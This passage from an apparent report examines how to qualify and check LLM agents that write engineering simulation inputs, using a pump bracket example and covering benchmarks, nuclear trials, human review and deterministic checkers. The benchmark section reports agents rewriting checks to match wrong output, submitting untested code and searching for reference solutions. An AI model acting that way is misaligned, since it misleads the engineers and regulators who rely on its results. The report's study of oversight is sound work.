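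**Solution verification** estimates the numerical error in one particular result. Suppose an engineer analyses the bracket on three meshes, each with elements half the size of the last, and gets stresses of 134, 140 and 141.5 megapascals. The first refinement changed the stress by 6 and the second by 1.5, a quarter as much. If the pattern continues, further refinements will add a total of 1.5/(4 − 1), or 0.5, and the stress will settle at 142, so the result from the finest mesh is about 0.5 megapascals too low.

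**Validation** compares the simulation with an experiment. If gauges on a prototype show 138 megapascals, the difference from the simulated 142 is 4. Some of that may come from numerical error, uncertain inputs or the measurement itself. V&V 20 combines these uncertainties as

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

With values of 0.5, 3 and 2 megapascals, u is about 3.6 megapascals. The error due to the physical model is then probably between 0.4 and 7.6 megapascals, and the engineer has to decide whether that is acceptable for this bracket.

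None of these fits the step in which a language model writes the input file. Code verification needs equations with known solutions, and the question of which loads act on a bracket isn't an equation. Solution verification needs something like mesh size that the engineer can refine until the error almost disappears. Running the language model a hundred times and taking the most common answer isn't an equivalent refinement, because the answers converge on what the model usually writes, which may be wrong. If the agent enters 4,000 newtons instead of 5,000, the results from the three meshes will still converge on 142.

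Validation comes closest to catching a bad input, because an experiment can reveal it. But if the test engineers take their load from the same file, they will apply the same 4,000 newtons to the prototype, and the results will agree with the simulation. Even a proper test of one bracket validates only that bracket's simulation and doesn't show whether the language model will set up the next one correctly.

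NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, is somewhat more useful here because it also covers where the inputs came from. NASA developed it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The first edition (2008) rated a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the pedigree of the inputs, and the qualifications of the people involved. A load that an agent took from an approved drawing could earn a good rating for pedigree if the source was recorded and checked, but a load that the model supplied from its training could not. The factor for people's qualifications would be awkward to apply because the agent now does part of the work those qualifications were supposed to cover.

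### The engineer who signs

For most buildings and bridges in the United States, nobody qualifies or dedicates the analysis software. A licensed engineer takes responsibility for the design and seals the drawings. State laws generally require the engineer to be in "responsible charge", which means directly controlling and personally supervising the work. The engineer can use any program, including a colleague's spreadsheet, and remains responsible if its results are wrong.

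Professional bodies have applied the same principle to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers stated in a 2024 policy that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace an engineer's training, experience and professional judgement. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers gave a more detailed opinion in Case 24-02, which concerns an engineer who used AI to draft a report and produce preliminary design documents for a groundwater project. The engineer gave the design documents only a cursory review before sealing them. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

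The board compared AI-assisted drafting with other technical tools that engineers direct and control, and didn't object to it in itself. It found the engineer's conduct unethical because the review was too superficial to count as responsible charge. The agent is therefore like an inexperienced assistant, whose work an engineer may seal after directing and thoroughly reviewing it.

The approach is flexible, and it avoids the question of how to qualify a language model. It also makes one person clearly responsible, which gives that person a strong reason to be careful. But a seal doesn't show that the calculation is right. Criterion III requires a check by someone other than the designer. On a small building, though, the engineer who ran the agent may be the only person who studies the calculation in detail. Building departments review plans but seldom have time to redo the analysis, and independent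 peer review is mostly for unusual or very tall structures.

Responsible charge also becomes harder to maintain as agents get faster. An engineer who supervised two assistants could follow how each calculation developed and ask about anything odd. An agent can deliver fifty finished calculations in a morning. If the engineer spends three minutes on each and seals them all, the drawings will look the same as they would after a thorough review.

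## Where errors enter an agent's calculation, and how often

An engineer with only three minutes for each calculation should look first for the mistakes that no software will report. Suppose an agent analyses the pump bracket with a finite-element program the company has already qualified. The table covers the work in order, from the requirement to the finished note. A boundary condition (fourth row) describes how the part is held at its edges.

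| Step | Typical error | Would the solver reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the requirement | Omits a load case, such as an earthquake while the pump is running | No |
| Choose the code clause and method | Uses a superseded clause | No |
| Collect the inputs | Misreads a value, or invents one that the documents don't contain | Only if the value is impossible, such as a negative thickness |
| Write the solver's input file | Wrong unit or wrong boundary condition | Only if the file breaks the format or leaves the part free to move |
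| Run the solver | Misspelled command or missing file | Yes, usually with an error message |
| Judge convergence | Accepts a mesh that is too coarse | Partly; the solver reports whether its equations converged, not whether the mesh is fine enough |
| Extract the results | Reads the wrong quantity, place or load case | No |
| Write the note | Draws a conclusion from an earlier run | No |

### Errors that the solver accepts

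A solver mostly catches errors of form. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an input file for a model of bending ducts in a sodium-cooled reactor. In 86 seconds, the agent looked up similar files, wrote a draft, ran a checking program three times and corrected three errors. The errors were invalid settings and a wrongly named block, which would probably have stopped the run even without the check. The user had supplied the material properties, and this kind of check would not catch a wrong stiffness.

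Errors of meaning are much harder to find. *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested agents on PHITS, a program that simulates how radiation passes through matter. One agent failed 29 tasks, and in 25 of them PHITS ran without an error. In one case the task called for a spectrum per unit of energy, but the agent chose the option that does not divide by energy. In another, the agent left out a keyword, so PHITS used its default and reported a different physical quantity.

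Units cause similar trouble in structural work, because many finite-element programs store numbers without units and leave the user to keep them consistent. If a drawing gives the pump's mass as 400 kilograms and the agent enters 400 for a load that should be in newtons, the stress in the bracket comes out at 14 megapascals instead of 136. The solver will report this without a warning, though an experienced engineer might find 14 suspiciously low.

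Boundary conditions are easy to get wrong when the agent has to read them from a picture. *VFEAgent* (2026) measured how well models detected the supports and loads in images of structural problems. Its purpose-built agent scored 0.60 out of 1, and three general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.46 and 0.54. Newer models may well do better.

Missing inputs can go unnoticed. The agent in *AutoSAM* used all 79 values that its users supplied in spreadsheets, but found only 45 of 51 items in PDF text. The reactor models ran despite the six omissions. The agent's instructions are to fill gaps using good engineering practice, and it labels the values it assumes. This design is sensible, but the labels help only if someone reads them before approving the model.

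A nuclear licensing task offers a useful comparison for the choice of clause. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a presentation by Fox, the head of the nuclear software company Nuclearn, shows Claude Opus 4.1 screening an event at a US power plant. Plant owners use this screening to find out whether a change needs the NRC's approval first. The industry's guide has two screening questions, but the model listed four and mixed in criteria from another stage of the procedure. Fox sells an alternative, and Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, but the answer looked professional enough that a reader without the guide at hand would probably have accepted it.

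Checking mesh convergence takes judgement, even when the solver runs successfully. In a linear analysis, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner has no finite value, so the computed stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. An agent could stop refining at a mesh that gives 158 megapascals, just under the limit of 160, and report a pass. It should instead model the corner's real radius or assess the stress with a method meant for sharp corners.

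If the agent gets each step of an eight-step calculation right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes 92% of calculations without a mistake. To get 99% of calculations right, it could make only about one error in 800 steps.

### What the solver's qualification covers

The solver's qualification doesn't cover the loads, supports and simplifications in the input file, and these can decide whether a part passes.

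Suppose a pump puts a 12,000-newton load on the middle of a 400-millimetre steel beam with the same cross-section as the earlier bracket. If the bolts hold both ends rigidly, the largest bending moment is FL/8 and the stress is 104 megapascals. If the ends can rotate, the moment is FL/4 and the stress is 208 megapascals, well above the limit. A qualified solver will compute both cases correctly. Which case is right depends on how stiff the bolted joints are, and a few lines in the input file specify which one the solver uses.

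Revising assumptions after a bad result is more dangerous when an agent does it, because it can do so very quickly. After a first run gives a stress of 208 megapascals, the agent might change the ends to rigid, run the solver again and report 104. Engineers also revise their assumptions, sometimes for good reasons, but they usually have to explain the change to a colleague.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* examined 249 attempts in which agents submitted wrong finite-element code. In 30 of them, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the check or reinterpreting the result instead of fixing the code. Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In another 15 attempts, the agent submitted code that it had changed after its last test. Language models sorted the failures into these categories, so the counts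 are approximate.

The most common weakness, found in 73% of the failed attempts, was that the agent's tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted mesh. In 28.5% of the failed attempts, the code and the agent's own check contained the same mistake, which is a common-cause error.

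A company that uses a qualified solver avoids many of these faults, because its agent doesn't write the finite-element code. But the agent still decides when its work is finished, so the same weak checks could let a bad input file through.

### What the benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) ran general-purpose coding agents on several simulation benchmarks. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models design tasks in nine fields, from structures to signal processing, and tested their proposals with simulations and scoring programs. The table gives the best result from each benchmark.

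| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score | Model and publication date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEM-Bench, extended (*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*) | 17 finite-element programs, five attempts each | The code matches a reference on every test input | 87.1% in a single response | Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 |
| FoamBench (Shi and Zhang) | 110 fluid-flow cases | The computed flow is close to a reference solution | 96.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, September 2026 |
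| FEABench (Shi and Zhang) | 15 physics and engineering problems | The benchmark's own criterion | 33.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, September 2026 |
| PHITSBench, files from scratch (Ji and Boriskina) | 86 radiation simulations | The file runs and closely reproduces reference results | 73% | GPT-5.4, July 2026 |
| EngDesign (Guo and colleagues) | 101 design tasks | The design meets every requirement | 34.4% | o3, September 2025 |

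The FoamBench score is impressive, but 4 failures in 110 cases are still compatible with a true error rate of about 8%, at 95% confidence. The score also depends on retries. The agent succeeded in 72% of cases with at most two program runs per case, typically one to make the mesh and one to solve, and in 96% with up to ten. Retries help most with errors that the solver's output reveals, and it doesn't reveal a wrong load.

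Agents using the same two models solved only 5 of the 15 FEABench problems (33%). *CAX-Agent* (2026) reports that in the original FEABench study, 88% of the generated commands could run, but completing whole problems remained difficult. The 33% score is probably out of date, since newer models from both companies were available by November. With only 15 problems, each one changes the score by nearly seven percentage points.

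Shi and Zhang warn that most simulation benchmarks check only whether the code runs. In four of the benchmarks they compare, a case passes if the run converges, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on all four. For a safety calculation, those scores are much less informative than the 96% on FoamBench, where results could be checked against a reference answer.

The most recent result is from the extended FEM-Bench, where GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each reached 82.4%, a little behind Fable 5.1. Success varied greatly by task. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one meshing task every time, but all the models together solved a task on the mathematics of a triangular plate element in only 4 of 75 attempts.

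Engineers also need to know whether an agent will succeed every time. The best agent working alone had a 78.8% chance of getting all three attempts at a task right, averaged over the tasks. Adding a separate tester raised the best figure to 88.8%.

The original *FEM-Bench* (2025) concluded that language models were not ready to implement or verify advanced scientific calculations on their own. The best models now write most of a harder set of programs correctly, but verification has improved less evenly. When the models had to write tests that accept correct code and reject faulty code, GPT-6 Astra's tests succeeded 82.6% of the time and Fable 5.1's 49.9%.

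EngDesign's results are too old to describe current agents, because the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Guo and colleagues found no model above 35% overall. The best scores were 50% on structural design and 29% on mechanical systems. The tasks are still useful because they test whether a design works rather than whether the answer matches a fixed text. A company could run its own agent on the 67 tasks that need no licensed software.

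PHITSBench is closer to the bracket agent's job, because the agent has to use an established program that is poorly covered on the public web. Without documents, GPT-5.4 wrote none of the 86 simulations correctly from scratch. With the manual and a specially written catalogue of PHITS rules, it got 57% right, and agents that could run PHITS and revise their files got 66% and 73%.

Revision sometimes introduced errors. Four of the 29 failures that Ji and Boriskina analysed were on tasks that the model had solved in a single response with the same documents. The agent had changed a correct part of the file while dealing with an unrelated warning.

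The model did far better when it started from a working file. Given a valid simulation and an instruction such as "change the material", it succeeded in 62 of 65 cases, even without the manual. A company could therefore have its agent adapt approved input files, with a comparison showing which lines changed. This wouldn't work for the first titanium bracket, because no approved file exists for it.

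An agent can match a reference file and still get the physics wrong, so Ji and Boriskina also gave one four standard problems with published answers. Three of its results agreed with those answers. In the fourth, its figure for how strongly lead absorbs gamma rays was 14% too low because it had counted scattered radiation along with the direct beam. A shield designed from that figure would be thicker than necessary, but in another problem, choosing the wrong output could just as easily make the shield too thin.

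These scores don't measure how often an agent gets a bracket calculation wrong. A simple bracket is easier than most of the benchmark problems, but its drawings are messier. The simulation tasks generally come with a description of the problem, so they mainly test the steps from the input file onwards. They show very little about whether an agent would notice that the requirement implies an earthquake load, or that the cited clause is out of date.

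### Three nuclear trials

Trials with safety documents come closer to those early steps, though none produced a design calculation. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) describe one at Idaho National Laboratory in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. They used a Microsoft drafting tool running GPT-4o to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in DOME, the laboratory's test facility for small reactors. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed and commented on the chapter.

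The analysts found details that belonged to other reactors. The chapter mentioned boric acid control and emergency core cooling, neither of which was part of this design. It gave a power of 600 megawatts, although DOME can host at most 20. The text also contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the tool's agents. Some omissions occurred because the tool couldn't read tables or images, and others because some design values didn't exist yet.

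The analysts estimated that the draft could save about half the time needed to write the document. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call this saving "demonstrated" in the study, which is too strong because nobody timed the work. The estimate also depends on reviewers finding the errors, which takes longer when a wrong value looks reasonable.

One of those values appeared when the team compared models on a single section. The design document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The GPT-4o tool wrote 10,500, which was in none of the sources. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right number. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average scores were 2.5 for the GPT-4o tool, 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Sonnet 4.6.

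The study's main results describe a model that was already old, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Even the winning text needs checking. A passage that Sinha Roy and colleagues praise for its technical detail describes a shutdown system in which two out of four channels must agree, then gives the number of channels as three. The design documents may contain the same mismatch, but a reviewer would have to consult them to find out.

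Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (April 2026) describes a similar trial by the Department of Energy. A tool from the company Everstar turned preliminary safety documents into chapter 5 of a reactor licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day, which the department said would normally take a team four to six weeks. According to a department spokesperson, an expert reviewer considered the result comparable to a "Revision 0" document, a first issue that people expect to revise.

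The tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a coolant normally runs between 700 and 750 degrees, and the safety analysis allows 800. If the application gives 800 as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant with no margin. Both numbers are in the source documents, so checking that every number has a source would not catch the error.

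The spokesperson also attributed gaps in the chapter to incomplete inputs, not to a failure of the tool. That is partly fair, and the tool did flag missing and inconsistent information. But engineers often work from incomplete documents, so a company would have to test the tool on such documents or exclude them from the tool's intended use. Nuclear News gives no count of errors.

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes the third effort, an attempt to have a chatbot write input files for SCALE, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's nuclear safety analysis software, and for COBRA-TF, another reactor program. Even when the chatbot had manuals and simple examples, its files were "very far from functional". The participants suggested an automatic input check that would let the model correct its drafts.

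By December 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory was building agents for this job. Slides in NARUC's *Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2025), a webinar for US utility regulators, show agents that write SCALE input, run the simulations and draft licensing reports. The laboratory's *ORNL FFESD Capabilities Factsheet June 2026* (2026) reports that it has established a method for validating agents that build models for confirmatory analysis, which consists of independent calculations that help a regulator check an applicant's results. Neither document gives a success rate. Until Oak Ridge publishes one, PHITSBench is probably the best guide, since PHITS and parts of SCALE do similar work.

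### Where to draw the tool boundary

Before a company can qualify an agent, it has to decide which parts belong to the tool. The candidates are the language model, the harness and its instructions, the documents the agent retrieves, and the programs it calls.

Test results for a model alone can't replace tests of the agent that a company actually uses, because performance depends too much on the rest of the agent. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in 33% of attempts when it answered in a single response, 66% with a simple harness and 45% with a more elaborate one. GPT-5.6 Luna solved one task five times out of five without a harness and never with the elaborate one. A vendor would probably prefer to qualify the model alone, because the same evidence could then support many customers.

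Adding the harness and instructions gives the company something it can describe and freeze. To keep the instructions fixed, the company could let engineers type only the job details into a form.

The documents an agent reads also matter. Reading the right tutorials raised the best FoamBench score from 81% to 96%, and the effect on PHITSBench was larger. Search settings matter too. When Sinha Roy and colleagues lowered the relevance a passage needed before the tool would use it, the text filled up with plausible features of nuclear plants in general. The text lost some of the plant's specific details when they raised the threshold to its maximum.

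A practical compromise is to divide the library. *AutoSAM* keeps the solver's manuals in a permanent folder and each user's project documents in another. The company could put the permanent folder inside the boundary, so a new edition of a manual or design code would count as a change to the tool. Project documents would be inputs, and the intended use would list the acceptable types.

The company can qualify the solver as part of the agent or separately. If the solver is part of the agent, the company tests the whole chain from drawing to final stress, which can hide errors that cancel out, and every solver update reopens the agent's qualification. If the solver is separate, it keeps its own qualification, and the input file gives people or programs a fixed place to inspect the agent's choices. Keeping the solver separate seems better for the bracket, but the company must also test how the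 agent reads the solver's output.

Limits on an agent's access are hard to enforce when it can freely use the web or a shared computer. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, some agents had internet access and downloaded files from the benchmark's public site, which held tasks from the earlier edition. In preliminary runs, agents had tried to find the reference solutions elsewhere on the computer, so the researchers isolated them. A company should therefore limit its agent to a fixed list of programs and folders.

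The company can also leave the agent outside every tool boundary and treat it as an inexperienced analyst. The solver would stay qualified, and so would any program that checks the agent's files. Nobody would have to list the agent's functions or freeze its weights, but the checks would have to catch a missing earthquake load or a joint wrongly modelled as rigid.

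## Checking the output: people, second models and deterministic checkers

If a company leaves its agent unqualified, its safety argument depends on showing that an engineer, a second language model or a conventional program would detect errors such as a missing earthquake load or a joint wrongly modelled as rigid. Researchers have measured how often people and language models miss mistakes in AI output, and the results are mostly discouraging. Conventional programs are more dependable, but they can check only what somebody has specified precisely.

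### Checks by people

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, which set out why people should accept a system as safe. The works variously proposed using a model to write the argument, look for weaknesses in it or translate it into formal logic. Only eight tested how well this worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that those studies had not shown that the proposed uses work. Some studies asked a model about notation that online manuals explain. Others asked it to reproduce small academic examples from papers published before its training data was collected, so it may have memorized them.

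The survey dates from May 2025 and covers models that are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about what current models can write. Its point about supervision is less dated. When a company gives the writing to a model, people stay in the process as supervisors. Graydon and Lehman note that supervising is a different task from doing the work, and that we don't know how well people do it. They also warn that automation can make the necessary thinking harder and more tempting to cut short.

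An engineer who does the bracket calculation has to find the load before going further, but one who reviews a finished note can read "F = 4,000 N" on the second line and continue without opening the drawing.

A small classroom study suggests how well people with some engineering training find a model's mistakes. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe exams in a Georgia Tech power-systems course in which students had to find the errors in ChatGPT's solution to a circuit problem. The 2023 solution, from GPT-4, contained nearly a dozen significant errors, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The 2025 solution, from the newer o1 model, contained three. Only 11 of 30 students found all three, and 7 found none.

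The main error in 2025 was in the model's method. The task was to choose components that limit reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The model's arithmetic was mostly correct, but its design allowed up to 48 units of reactive power, while the best design allows at most 24. A student checking the solution line by line would have found little wrong with it.

The two classes had different students and slightly different problems, so the comparison is rough. The next model, o3, also got both problems essentially right. But the study fits a pattern that should worry a company with a good agent, because the remaining errors are rarer and harder to see. One student solved the 2025 problem before reading the model's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed.

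Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

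The effect may be smaller for engineers, who can redo a sum, whereas a radiologist has to rely on judgement. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than most companies would tolerate. However, some steps in a calculation are judgements too, such as whether a bolted joint is stiff enough to count as rigid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more when it is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. This is relevant to an agent's calculation note, which consists largely of explanation.

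Giving the reviewer an AI assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The model's comments had redirected their attention. Similarly, a reviewer of the bracket could spend ten minutes on the agent's rounding and never ask where the load figure came from.

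These problems get worse as the volume of output grows. At *AI in a Safety Workflow*, a one-day Safety Critical Systems Club event in London in October 2026, Ben Fulford of the engineering consultancy BMT described using language models for a HAZOP. This is a hazard study in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or reversed. Fulford's first attempt got about 80% of the study right, and the mistakes were easy to spot, so having an engineer check every line was a sensible safeguard. Fulford's newer tool produces thousands of lines of accurate output in minutes. Fulford argued that nobody can properly review all of them, and that asking people to try turns human oversight into "theatre".

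If five lines of a 5,000-line output are wrong, an engineer who spends 30 seconds on each line needs about 42 hours to review it and comes to an error roughly once per working day. Few people can read carefully for that long when errors are so rare.

A more accurate agent can leave fewer undetected errors even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If an agent is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers miss 5% of its errors, 1% of its results are wrong and undetected. If a better agent is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers miss half of its errors, the figure is 0.5%. But the company can't multiply the new agent's error rate by the reviewers' miss rate for the old agent and claim 0.05%.

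Reviewers may also lose skill over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses developers' views to build a theory that large volumes of AI-written code make reviews shallower, which leaves developers with less of the understanding they need for later reviews. The theory is based on opinions, not measurements, but the same mechanism is plausible for stress calculations.

One quick remedy is to have the engineer do a little of the work before seeing the agent's. For the bracket, the engineer could list the load cases and roughly estimate the stress from the drawing, and only then open the note. This takes perhaps 15 minutes, and a missing earthquake load would show up as a difference between the two lists. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing AI tools with other ways of helping people, such as checklists. A checklist of load cases might catch the same omission with almost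 no effort.

Fulford would put more effort into the workflow around the model, including deciding what information the model receives, constraining its output, and running checks before anything reaches a person. A second model would pick out the parts that most need an engineer's attention. An error in a part that the second model does not flag may get no human review.

### Checks by a second model

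The value of a second check depends on how many of the same errors it misses as the first. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, and two checks each miss 10% of them. The first check misses 100. If the second check is independent, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all the errors get past both checks. If it misses half of those 100, 5% get past both.

When an agent gets 2% of its calculations wrong and each of two checks misses 10% of errors, one calculation in 5,000 will contain an undetected error if the checks are independent, but one in 1,000 will if 5% of errors get past both. A company can't distinguish these cases by testing the checks separately, because each check misses 10% of errors in both cases. It has to put the same errors through both checks and count those that neither finds. With 200 planted errors, it should expect about two if the checks are independent and about ten if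 they overlap this much.

The 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor recount is the classic measurement of such overlap. Knight and Leveson describe it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 tests with joint failures.

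The students were told not to discuss the project, but they made the same mistakes independently, and programs from different universities often failed on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these faults, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

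Knight and Leveson were also responding to engineers who had proposed testing safety-critical software by writing two versions, running both on many inputs, and assuming that the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. Nobody would then have to work out the right answers. A company might now be tempted to use two agents the same way on a set of drawings, but in either case agreement can't reveal a mistake that both make.

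Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening of 200 tests. In a million further tests, there were 429 on which two or more of the 48 programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

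Most of the failing programs had trouble with the same piece of geometry, where the specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agent systems.

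Ron and colleagues found that redundancy still helped. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. The remaining trios failed 416 times on average and at most 419 times. The vote removed most of the mistakes unique to one program but had almost no effect on a shared mistake.

Language models that judge other people's work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items and measured φ, the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of k judges is then worth about

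k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. According to the formula, adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the answer key. At these rates, if a company accepted unanimous verdicts and sent everything else to an engineer, the engineer would receive about two thirds of the items, and up to 15% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

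The overlap was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Legal questions differ from stress calculations, but an agent that applies a superseded clause of a design code makes much the same kind of error as a model that gets a legal question wrong.

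A company can reduce the overlap by choosing a checking model from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base, made more similar errors. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. A likely reason, given by Bloomfield (2025) in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, is that different models learn from much the same training material.

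Overlap can also distort an estimate of how many errors remain. Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini separately list possible weaknesses in a safety argument, then tried a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Suppose two models each find 20 errors and have 10 in common. The estimate is 40, and they have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. If shared habits raise the overlap to 16, the estimate falls to 25 and they have found 24, so the company would wrongly conclude that the review was nearly complete. Bloomfield estimated about 70 weaknesses from a list of 40, but called the estimate speculative.

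The models in that trial missed the weakness that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) reported similar results with four models that reviewed assurance cases. The models were useful assistants, but some of their reviews were too generic to help, and people still had to refine the reviews. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better reviewers.

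A second model can still be useful. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), a benchmark of mechanical simulations, the best proprietary model found about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the simpler levels. A check that finds errors in specialists' careful work is worth running. But it is a mistake to multiply its miss rate by another checker's and present the product as evidence.

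The second model should start from the drawing, not from the first agent's note, just as an engineer doing an alternate calculation would. The company can have it produce its own list of loads, then compare the two lists with a short script. The company should judge the result by the errors both models make, not by how different their notes look. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes this distinction for programs, measuring separately how differently two are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

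Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A company might be able to show that two models together miss fewer than 5% of planted errors, but it has no practical way to show that they miss fewer than one in a million.

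### Deterministic checkers

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 do. A company can exploit this by using a small qualified checker to check the output of an unqualified generator, such as an agent. The agent can reach its answer in any way. The checker is a conventional program that applies fixed rules, returns the same verdict every time for the same input, and rejects any output that breaks a rule.

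Qualifying a checker instead of the code generator can take much less work. For level A airborne software, a generator whose output nobody else verified would need TQL-1, while a checker, which can miss an error but not introduce one, needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. The checker also stays the same when the company replaces the model.

Leif Driebold of BTC Embedded Systems, which sells verification tools, recommended this approach at the Safety Critical Systems Club event, arguing that AI output should be trusted only after independent, deterministic verification. The methods are old, but they used to be slow and expensive because engineers had to write requirements in formal language and set up each project by hand. Driebold expects AI to do much of that preparation, while acceptance of the output still depends on the deterministic checks.

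**Proof checking** is the purest form of deterministic checking. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the checker tests them one at a time. The checker's core can be small enough for people to review closely, even when a large model found the proof.

Suppose the agent has to show that a family of brackets is strong enough. The beam formula gives the stress as 6FL/(bh²), which is largest when the load F and length L are as large as possible and the width b and depth h are as small as possible. If F is at most 4,000 newtons, L at most 200 millimetres, b at least 60 millimetres and h at least 24 millimetres, the stress can't exceed 139 megapascals. An agent could write this out as a formal proof, and the checker would confirm it for every bracket in the range. If the agent made up a step, the checker would reject the proof.

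But the proof assumes that the pump puts 4,000 newtons on the bracket. If the load is actually 5,000 newtons, the proof is still valid and the checker will still accept it.

**Formal verification of generated code** works in a similar way. Suppose an agent writes a function that averages two sensor readings on a processor whose whole numbers can't exceed 32,767. The obvious code adds the readings and halves the sum. If both readings are 20,000, the sum is too large to store and the result is wrong. Ordinary tests could easily miss the problem because there are more than four billion possible pairs of readings.

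A verifier such as ESBMC translates the code and a requirement, such as "the result lies between the two readings", into a logical formula. It then searches for a pair of readings that breaks the requirement, and either finds one, which an engineer can try out, or proves that none exists. Some verifiers check loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so the engineer needs to know what a passing result covers.

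Suppose the two readings are temperatures, and a heater must switch off when either passes 90 degrees. One sensor reads 60 and the other 110. The average is 85, so the heater stays on. The code meets the requirement given to the verifier, but that requirement should have specified the higher reading.

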